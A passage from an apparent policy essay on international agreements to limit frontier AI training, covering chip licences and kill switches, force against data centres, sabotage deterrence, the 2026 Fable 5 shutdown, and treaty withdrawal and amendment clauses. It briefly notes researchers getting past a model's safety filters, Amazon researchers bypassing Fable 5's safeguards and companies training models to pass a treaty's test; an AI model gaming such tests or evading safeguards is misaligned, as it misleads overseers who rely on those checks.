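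Fixed rules are fairer because they would block the same jobs on American and Kenyan chips. Licences are more flexible, but the parties have to decide how long each one lasts. With 30-day licences, a site with 10,000 H100s could use ten times the compute MIRI's limit allows before its chips stopped. Three-day licences would keep the site close to the limit, but a broken connection or a dispute over one signature could then shut down compliant data centres within days.

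Rivals would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could build its own security processor, and a chip would lock unless the two processors agreed. Neither bloc could then secretly bypass the rules by itself. If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But a hidden flaw in the licence system might let one bloc switch off the other's chips, and the millions of chips already in use would lack the mechanism until their owners replaced or refitted them.

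MIRI mentions a blunter option, in which the United States and China install kill switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. In a crisis, each might fear that the other would use its switch first, and a false alarm could destroy machines worth billions of dollars. Switches that only shut clusters down temporarily would deter almost as well, and the parties could reverse a mistake.

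### Force and the risk of war

Article XII of MIRI's draft allows a party to use force as a last resort if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. The party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, though the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

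The draft cites several precedents, all against states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous. Suppose a forbidden project has a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and bombing it would reduce this to 5 percent. If the attack also had a 5 percent chance of starting an equally bad nuclear war, it would make nobody safer. The attack might not end the project, because someone could have copied the model elsewhere. Force can also end inspections, as when Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks of the 2025 strikes.

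The legal basis for attacking data centres is also weak. MIRI relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and experts disagree about whether it would lead to one. A state outside the treaty has not promised to refrain from retaliation, and a party to the treaty may break such a promise if its data centres are attacked.

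MIRI replies that leaders who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them may respond only to the threat of force. It also argues that states that feel threatened enough will use force regardless of any treaty, so it is better to write down the conditions for using it. The second argument is reasonable, but written permission may also make an attack easier to justify. A safer clause would require a public finding by independent inspectors before any strike and state that the treaty does not expand states' existing right of self-defence.

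### Can a coalition contain the states outside it?

A government that refuses to join an AI treaty could welcome the developers that other countries restrict. In 2025 MIRI estimated that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A halt would therefore have to restrain states that never agreed to it.

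The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a coalition could enforce the agreement across states if it includes the United States, China and the countries that make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the supply of the specialised memory the chips need. An outside country could hardly replace all these suppliers. Members would also monitor their own data centres so that outsiders could not rent chips there.

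The coalition would restrict people as well as hardware. Members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and could arrest those who went abroad to do it. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a precedent for these payments. States that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring.

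This argument is convincing for a country with few chips but weaker for one that already has hundreds of thousands. MIRI's team calls it vital that countries with that many chips join. The team also admits that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Members that doubted they could stop that state might then abandon the treaty and race too.

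Containment also weakens as training methods improve. Without better methods, 1,000 smuggled H100s would need 40 years to match the largest training runs of 2025. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips would need only one year after a little over three years of progress. Methods would probably improve more slowly if most of the world had stopped the research. Outsiders could also start from an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

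The coalition should therefore use its strongest tools to persuade the few states with large stocks of chips. Trade incentives like those in the Montreal Protocol would probably be enough for the other states, and much less dangerous than threats of force.

### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states can deter each other without any agreement. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Each state would expect a bid for dominance to fail, so none would try.

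This arrangement needs no inspectors or ratification, and it applies to states that would never sign a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make it more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that rivals would know when to act. A government that watched only chips and electricity could miss a breakthrough in training methods, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid to dominate the world. Nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger, because governments can detect a missile attack.

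Sabotage is also less certain than nuclear retaliation, as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney stress in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Suppose rivals detect half of all projects and stop 60 percent of those they detect. They would stop only 30 percent of projects. A state that would gain 100 from success would be deterred only if it would lose more than 233 from failure (0.7 × 100 ÷ 0.3). It might lose far less than that from a wrecked training run, since it could repair the data centre and try again. It could also hide its next project, which would make every later judgement harder.

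States will probably keep the option of sabotage whether or not they sign a treaty. A treaty can make sabotage less likely, because a training limit tells every state which training runs could provoke it, and inspections let a compliant state prove that it has stayed within the limit. Without inspections, a state under suspicion can only deny wrongdoing, and its rivals have little reason to believe the denial.

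### Stopping a company

To comply with a treaty, a state must be able to stop its own developers. The US government has shown that it can do so within hours. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

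The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic answered that other public models could already do the same things. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners that used Mythos 5. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

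The legal basis was uncertain. Export controls usually cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers, but never receive the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as an export, partly because the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the authority plausible but the facts disputed, and urges Congress to set standards and define a process.

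Anthropic had no clear way to appeal. The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs an export licence. It often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The U.S. Code exempts most decisions under the export control law from the act that normally lets people challenge federal agencies in court. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, noted that the same exemption in an earlier law made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

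A company can still argue that an agency went beyond the powers Congress gave it. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued partly on that ground. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic got its models back through nineteen days of private negotiation. It agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

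The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* proposes a better procedure. The government would publish its criteria, give companies a way to appeal, and send Congress a written finding of harm within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

So far the government has moved towards more secrecy. It reportedly finished a framework for frontier models in August. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A week later Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil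 Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

The June order would have done little to enforce a training limit. It stopped people from using two finished models, but Anthropic's American staff could have gone on training a larger one. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was also hard to sustain because other developers still offered similar capabilities. A treaty could ease that problem by putting foreign competitors under the same rule.

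The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic before the order, having labelled it a supply-chain risk. Restraining a company the government likes would be a harder test, because the same officials might hesitate to stop a contractor whose illegal training run could help the armed forces. Critics raise this worry mostly about China, but it applies to every government that depends on its AI companies.

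A treaty should therefore require each party to give a named regulator the power to halt a training run immediately. The regulator would give written reasons, and a court would decide within, for example, 14 days whether the halt should continue. The halt has to come before the hearing because 10,000 H100s could use nearly five times MIRI's limit in two weeks. If the regulator was wrong, the company would lose two weeks and could claim compensation. Other parties to the treaty should be able to ask the regulator why it did not act, since a company won't challenge a decision to let its own training run continue.

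### Winning approval in the United States

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because it requires American ratification.

An administration could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority. Congress did this in 1972 for the first agreement that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The law approving the agreement could also create the regulator and set penalties for companies, whereas a treaty often needs a separate law before American courts can enforce it. But a later Congress could repeal the law by simple majority too.

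A president can also make a political commitment without asking Congress, as Barack Obama did with the Iran deal. This is the fastest route, but it gives inspectors no new legal powers, and the next president can drop the commitment. If China expected that to happen, it would be less willing to close data centres or open its military sites. Drafters could start warnings and exchanges of information under a political commitment, and leave limits that take years to reverse until Congress has voted on them.

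### Who bears the cost of enforcement

Stronger enforcement would improve security if it stopped dangerous projects without starting a war. States would lose some sovereignty, because foreign governments could shut down their computers or punish them for decisions made at home. This loss would be much easier to defend if a state had agreed to the penalty in advance, but under MIRI's draft, even states that never agreed to the treaty could face sabotage and bombing.

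Weak states would suffer most under the rules proposed so far. If inspectors found an illegal computing cluster in Ghana, the United States and China could cut off the country's chips within days, and its hospitals might lose the AI services they relied on. But the United States could block a finding about a cluster in Texas. Three clauses would make enforcement more equal. An accused state would have no vote on its own case, the first penalties would start automatically after an independent panel confirmed a breach, and medical and emergency services would keep their access to AI. The great powers would probably resist the first two, but smaller states could refuse to admit inspectors until the same procedure applied to everyone.

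Enforcement can also reach individuals. Under the rules that MIRI's team proposes, a Canadian researcher who took a job in a country outside the treaty could risk arrest on returning home, even if her work was legal where she did it. In a footnote, the team also suggests exploring whether deliberately building superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court would be the obvious place to try such a case, but neither the United States nor China has joined it, so the researchers most likely to build superintelligence would be the hardest to bring to trial. A fairer clause would punish only people who knew their work was banned, and would let researchers ask a public body beforehand whether it was.

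## Setting how the agreement changes and ends

A government that dislikes a treaty can usually leave after giving notice, wait for the treaty to expire, or block the updates that keep it useful, all without breaking it. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that 70 percent of a sample of international agreements let members withdraw. Only about 6 percent had no withdrawal clause, escape clause (which excuses a party from a duty in an emergency) or end date.

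A limit on AI also needs a way to end once it has achieved its purpose. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and none of them contains a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. Their terms for ending mainly cover a state that wants to leave early.

### Four treaties that states left or let expire

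The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members until the end of 1936. Any member could end it for everyone on or after that date by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. The limits stayed in force for two more years, which the United States, Britain and France used to negotiate a successor that Japan did not join. The new treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches but let the limit rise to 16 if Japan or another member of the old treaty refused to accept it, and the limit did rise.

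The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, had no end date. A party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002 because, President George W. Bush said, the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and hostile states. Russia could object but had nowhere to appeal, because each party judged for itself what was extraordinary. It responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on nuclear missiles. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, a party could call almost any breakthrough an extraordinary event.

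The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause with three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and argued that it had only that one day left to wait. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. As Finke records, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty should state that a government which cancels its notice must give the full notice again if it later decides to leave, and that leaving does not excuse earlier violations.

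New START had a ten-year term that the parties could extend only once, by up to five years, which they did in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although the treaty gave it no right to do so. It stopped the inspections and data exchanges but promised to respect the treaty's limits, and later offered to keep observing them informally after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to that offer. The next day, according to the Center for Global Security Research's (2026) summary of his speech, a senior American official argued that any new agreement must cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons and take account of China's build-up. Because the parties had already used the one extension, keeping the limits legally binding would have required a new treaty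 and another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Negotiators often assume that a better treaty will replace one that expires. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) counted 17 new arms agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. An end date is therefore riskier than it looks when relations are good.

### Seven conditions for loosening the limits

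Finke calls a condition that loosens the limits once it is met a relaxation condition. He expects the parties to raise a training limit in steps rather than abolish it at once, and judges possible conditions by four tests:

- Accuracy: does the condition show whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to meet it without becoming safer?
- Verifiability: can every party tell when it has been met?
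- Preservation of sovereignty: does a state keep a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks?
- Precedent: have states used something similar successfully?

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
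| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement. He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

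A fixed end date is easy to check but isn't tied to the danger, and developers could stockpile chips for the day the limits end. Setting no end condition also causes difficulty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause unless all parties consent or the treaty implies a right to leave. A state could also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but the test is strict. Finke thinks one likely case is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

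The grades understate the problem with counting incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and governments that wanted them lifted would have a reason to hide accidents, which would undermine any warning channel between governments. A quiet year with today's models would also be weak evidence about stronger ones. Requiring a joint AI project is easier to verify, but a state whose membership was essential could keep the limits in place by refusing to join.

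### Why preparedness is hard to verify

Preparedness covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects. It is the most accurate condition because it concerns the danger itself. But it has no unit of measurement, so the parties would have to ask experts to judge it or choose a proxy test.

An expert council could estimate the chance that unrestricted AI development would cause human extinction within, for example, 25 years, but governments would have nothing to check the estimate against. If the council estimated 2 percent, compared with 1 percent if the limits stayed, one government might consider the extra risk acceptable and another might not. A third might care more about unemployment, which the estimate leaves out.

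Narrower questions are easier to settle. The parties could require mathematical proof that a system will not produce certain harmful outputs, although many developers think such proofs are infeasible. They could also require researchers to explain a model's outputs fully from its inner workings, but researchers have not agreed on what would count as a full explanation.

A test against attackers is the most practical of these options, but a system that passes can still be vulnerable. Anthropic paid people to try to get past filters that block harmful requests. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

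A test in which no attack succeeds proves little. If testers have no success in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one success per 1,000 hours, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, attackers who spent 100,000 hours on the released model would succeed about 100 times. A longer test would lower that figure, but only for the kinds of attack the testers had thought of. Companies would also train their models to pass whatever test the treaty named.

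### Five years to write the conditions

Finke proposes starting the limits now and writing the conditions for lifting them later. The Vienna Convention on ozone also left the details until later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree to them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

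The delay is sensible because researchers would see how safety work progressed under the limits before anyone set the test. A temporary agreement may also be easier to sign. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that states limit the duration of agreements more often when the future is less certain.

The weakness is that a state that wanted to resume large training runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limit to expire. A drafter could make this less rewarding by having the limit rise gradually instead of disappearing. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP tripled each year after the fifth, it would take another 5.7 years to reach the size of the largest training runs of 2025. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, developers would reach the equivalent of those runs in just under three years, which is still much better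 than within a few months of the limit expiring.

### Is four months' notice enough?

Finke chose four months to guard against an outside state that has obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. According to the figures he cites, the fastest frontier data centre so far took about 4 months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale should take 12 months. The table assumes that a member gives notice on the day construction begins.

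| | Site built in 4 months | Site built in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Member gives 4 months' notice | Free when the site opens | Free 8 months before it opens |
| Member gives 12 months' notice | Free 8 months after it opens | Free when the site opens |

Four months is therefore just enough in the worst case, and only if the member notices the fast site at once. If it took three months to notice, it would not be free until three months after the site opened. Four months would be more than enough for a gigawatt site.

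The same period looks much too short if the danger comes from the state that leaves. That state could build a data centre during its notice period and start training on the day it was free. The other members would have four months to change its mind, and sanctions usually take longer to work. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when they must deal with enforcement problems. Finke's four-month period is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements he compares it with.

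MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. The state must also give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Compliance would protect the remaining members, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would be unlikely to surrender its best hardware before leaving. MIRI mentions placing key data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left. The United States and China would probably refuse to depend on a third country in this way.

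It might be better to treat the two dangers separately. An outsider catching up threatens all the members, so the treaty could raise the limit for all of them once inspectors or several intelligence services had confirmed the outsider's site. The 1936 naval treaty had a similar provision for its limit on gun size. Members could then be required to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, because they would no longer need to leave quickly to keep up with outsiders. Raising the limit would need a high standard of proof, since a government that wanted larger training runs might exaggerate what an outsider was building.

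A long withdrawal period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, and his successor rejoined within months. The United States has since left again, so the delay protected the agreement only while voters were divided about it.

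### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

If the training threshold were in the treaty's main text, changing it could require every party to ratify again, which can take years or never happen. For example, the United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales, but never ratified it, and announced in April 2019 that it would abandon it (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

A technical annex lets the parties update a treaty's limits without ratifying it again. The main text forbids training runs above "the threshold in Annex A", the annex gives the number, and another article sets out who may change the annex and by what vote. A state that ratifies the treaty consents to that procedure as well as to the first number, so later changes bind it.

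Article XIV of the earlier draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* lets a majority of the council change technical definitions. A change to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures is an amendment, which a third of the parties must agree to consider and all must accept. If the council recommends a proposal, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Treating silence as consent saves time, but a single objection still stops the change.

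Even an annex that members can amend without a new ratification can be slow to change. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in England in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to the control lists in its annex. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would become about twelve times as efficient over the same period.

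A faster procedure gives more power to whoever runs it. Suppose experts may cut the limit to a third once a year, which would only keep pace with threefold yearly progress. After five cuts, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have fallen to about 4 × 10²¹, and research that was legal when parliaments approved the treaty would violate it. The treaty could let the experts make each yearly change but require the parties to vote once the total change exceeded tenfold. It could also give parliaments 60 days to object before an ordinary change took effect, and let an emergency change start at once but lapse unless parliaments confirmed it.

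### Changes that start automatically

A trigger is whatever sets a treaty procedure in motion, such as a date, a measurement or a complaint from another state. Josephine Schwab compares triggers in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons agreements since 1963 that include the United States, Russia or China. She asks whether nuclear agreements have a distinct design, and whether that design could transfer to AI, which is harder to inspect physically.

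*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), from the same research event in April 2026, argues that inspections should start automatically because states tend not to request a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms agreements on the strength of their verification, giving extra weight to automatic inspections and deep access. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory, scored above the average for agreements on high-risk weapons, partly because of its automatic triggers. The four highest-scoring agreements were START, New START, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2015 Iran deal, and none of them still operates. Good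 inspection clauses evidently do not keep an agreement in force when a government wants to leave or the agreement's term runs out.

The same idea could apply to the limits. Each year the technical body could measure how much more efficient training had become and divide the limit by that figure, unless the council voted to stop it. No single government could then use its veto to keep an outdated limit in place. Raising the limit should still require a vote, because the parties can reverse a mistaken cut but cannot recall a dangerous model. The measurement would also need protection, since a developer that wanted a higher limit could hide its best methods from the testers.

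### Who may leave and who may keep the limits

An easy exit protects sovereignty and can make a treaty more attractive, since a state that joins can leave if the others cheat. It also weakens security, because every member must plan for a rival leaving. For limits on training, security should probably count for more than sovereignty, provided the members have a joint remedy against outsiders.

Withdrawal also raises a question of accountability within each country. President Bush withdrew the United States from the missile defence treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it in 1972. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government withdrew its notice. An AI treaty could require each party to declare, when it joins, which national body must approve a withdrawal, so that rivals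 would know whether its leader could withdraw alone.

MIRI's draft has unlimited duration, which creates the opposite risk that its limits could outlast the need for them. Even if researchers found a reliable way to control more capable models, the United States or China could veto a higher limit to preserve its own lead, and everyone else would go without those models' benefits. The inspectorate might also exaggerate the remaining danger, since its budget and its staff's jobs would depend on the limits.

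Under the draft, all parties meet every three years and can discuss such problems, but they have no power to solve them. A stronger clause would require the council to publish each year its reasons for keeping the limits. It would also let a large majority of all parties raise the limits after an independent panel had found that the agreed safety conditions were met. The leading powers might object that this exposed them to a risk they did not accept, so they could keep a veto for only the first five years, when the evidence would be weakest.

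The duty to protect or delete data-centre logs left over from inspections should continue after a state withdraws or the agreement ends. Otherwise, a government could still search those logs once the treaty's privacy rules had lapsed.
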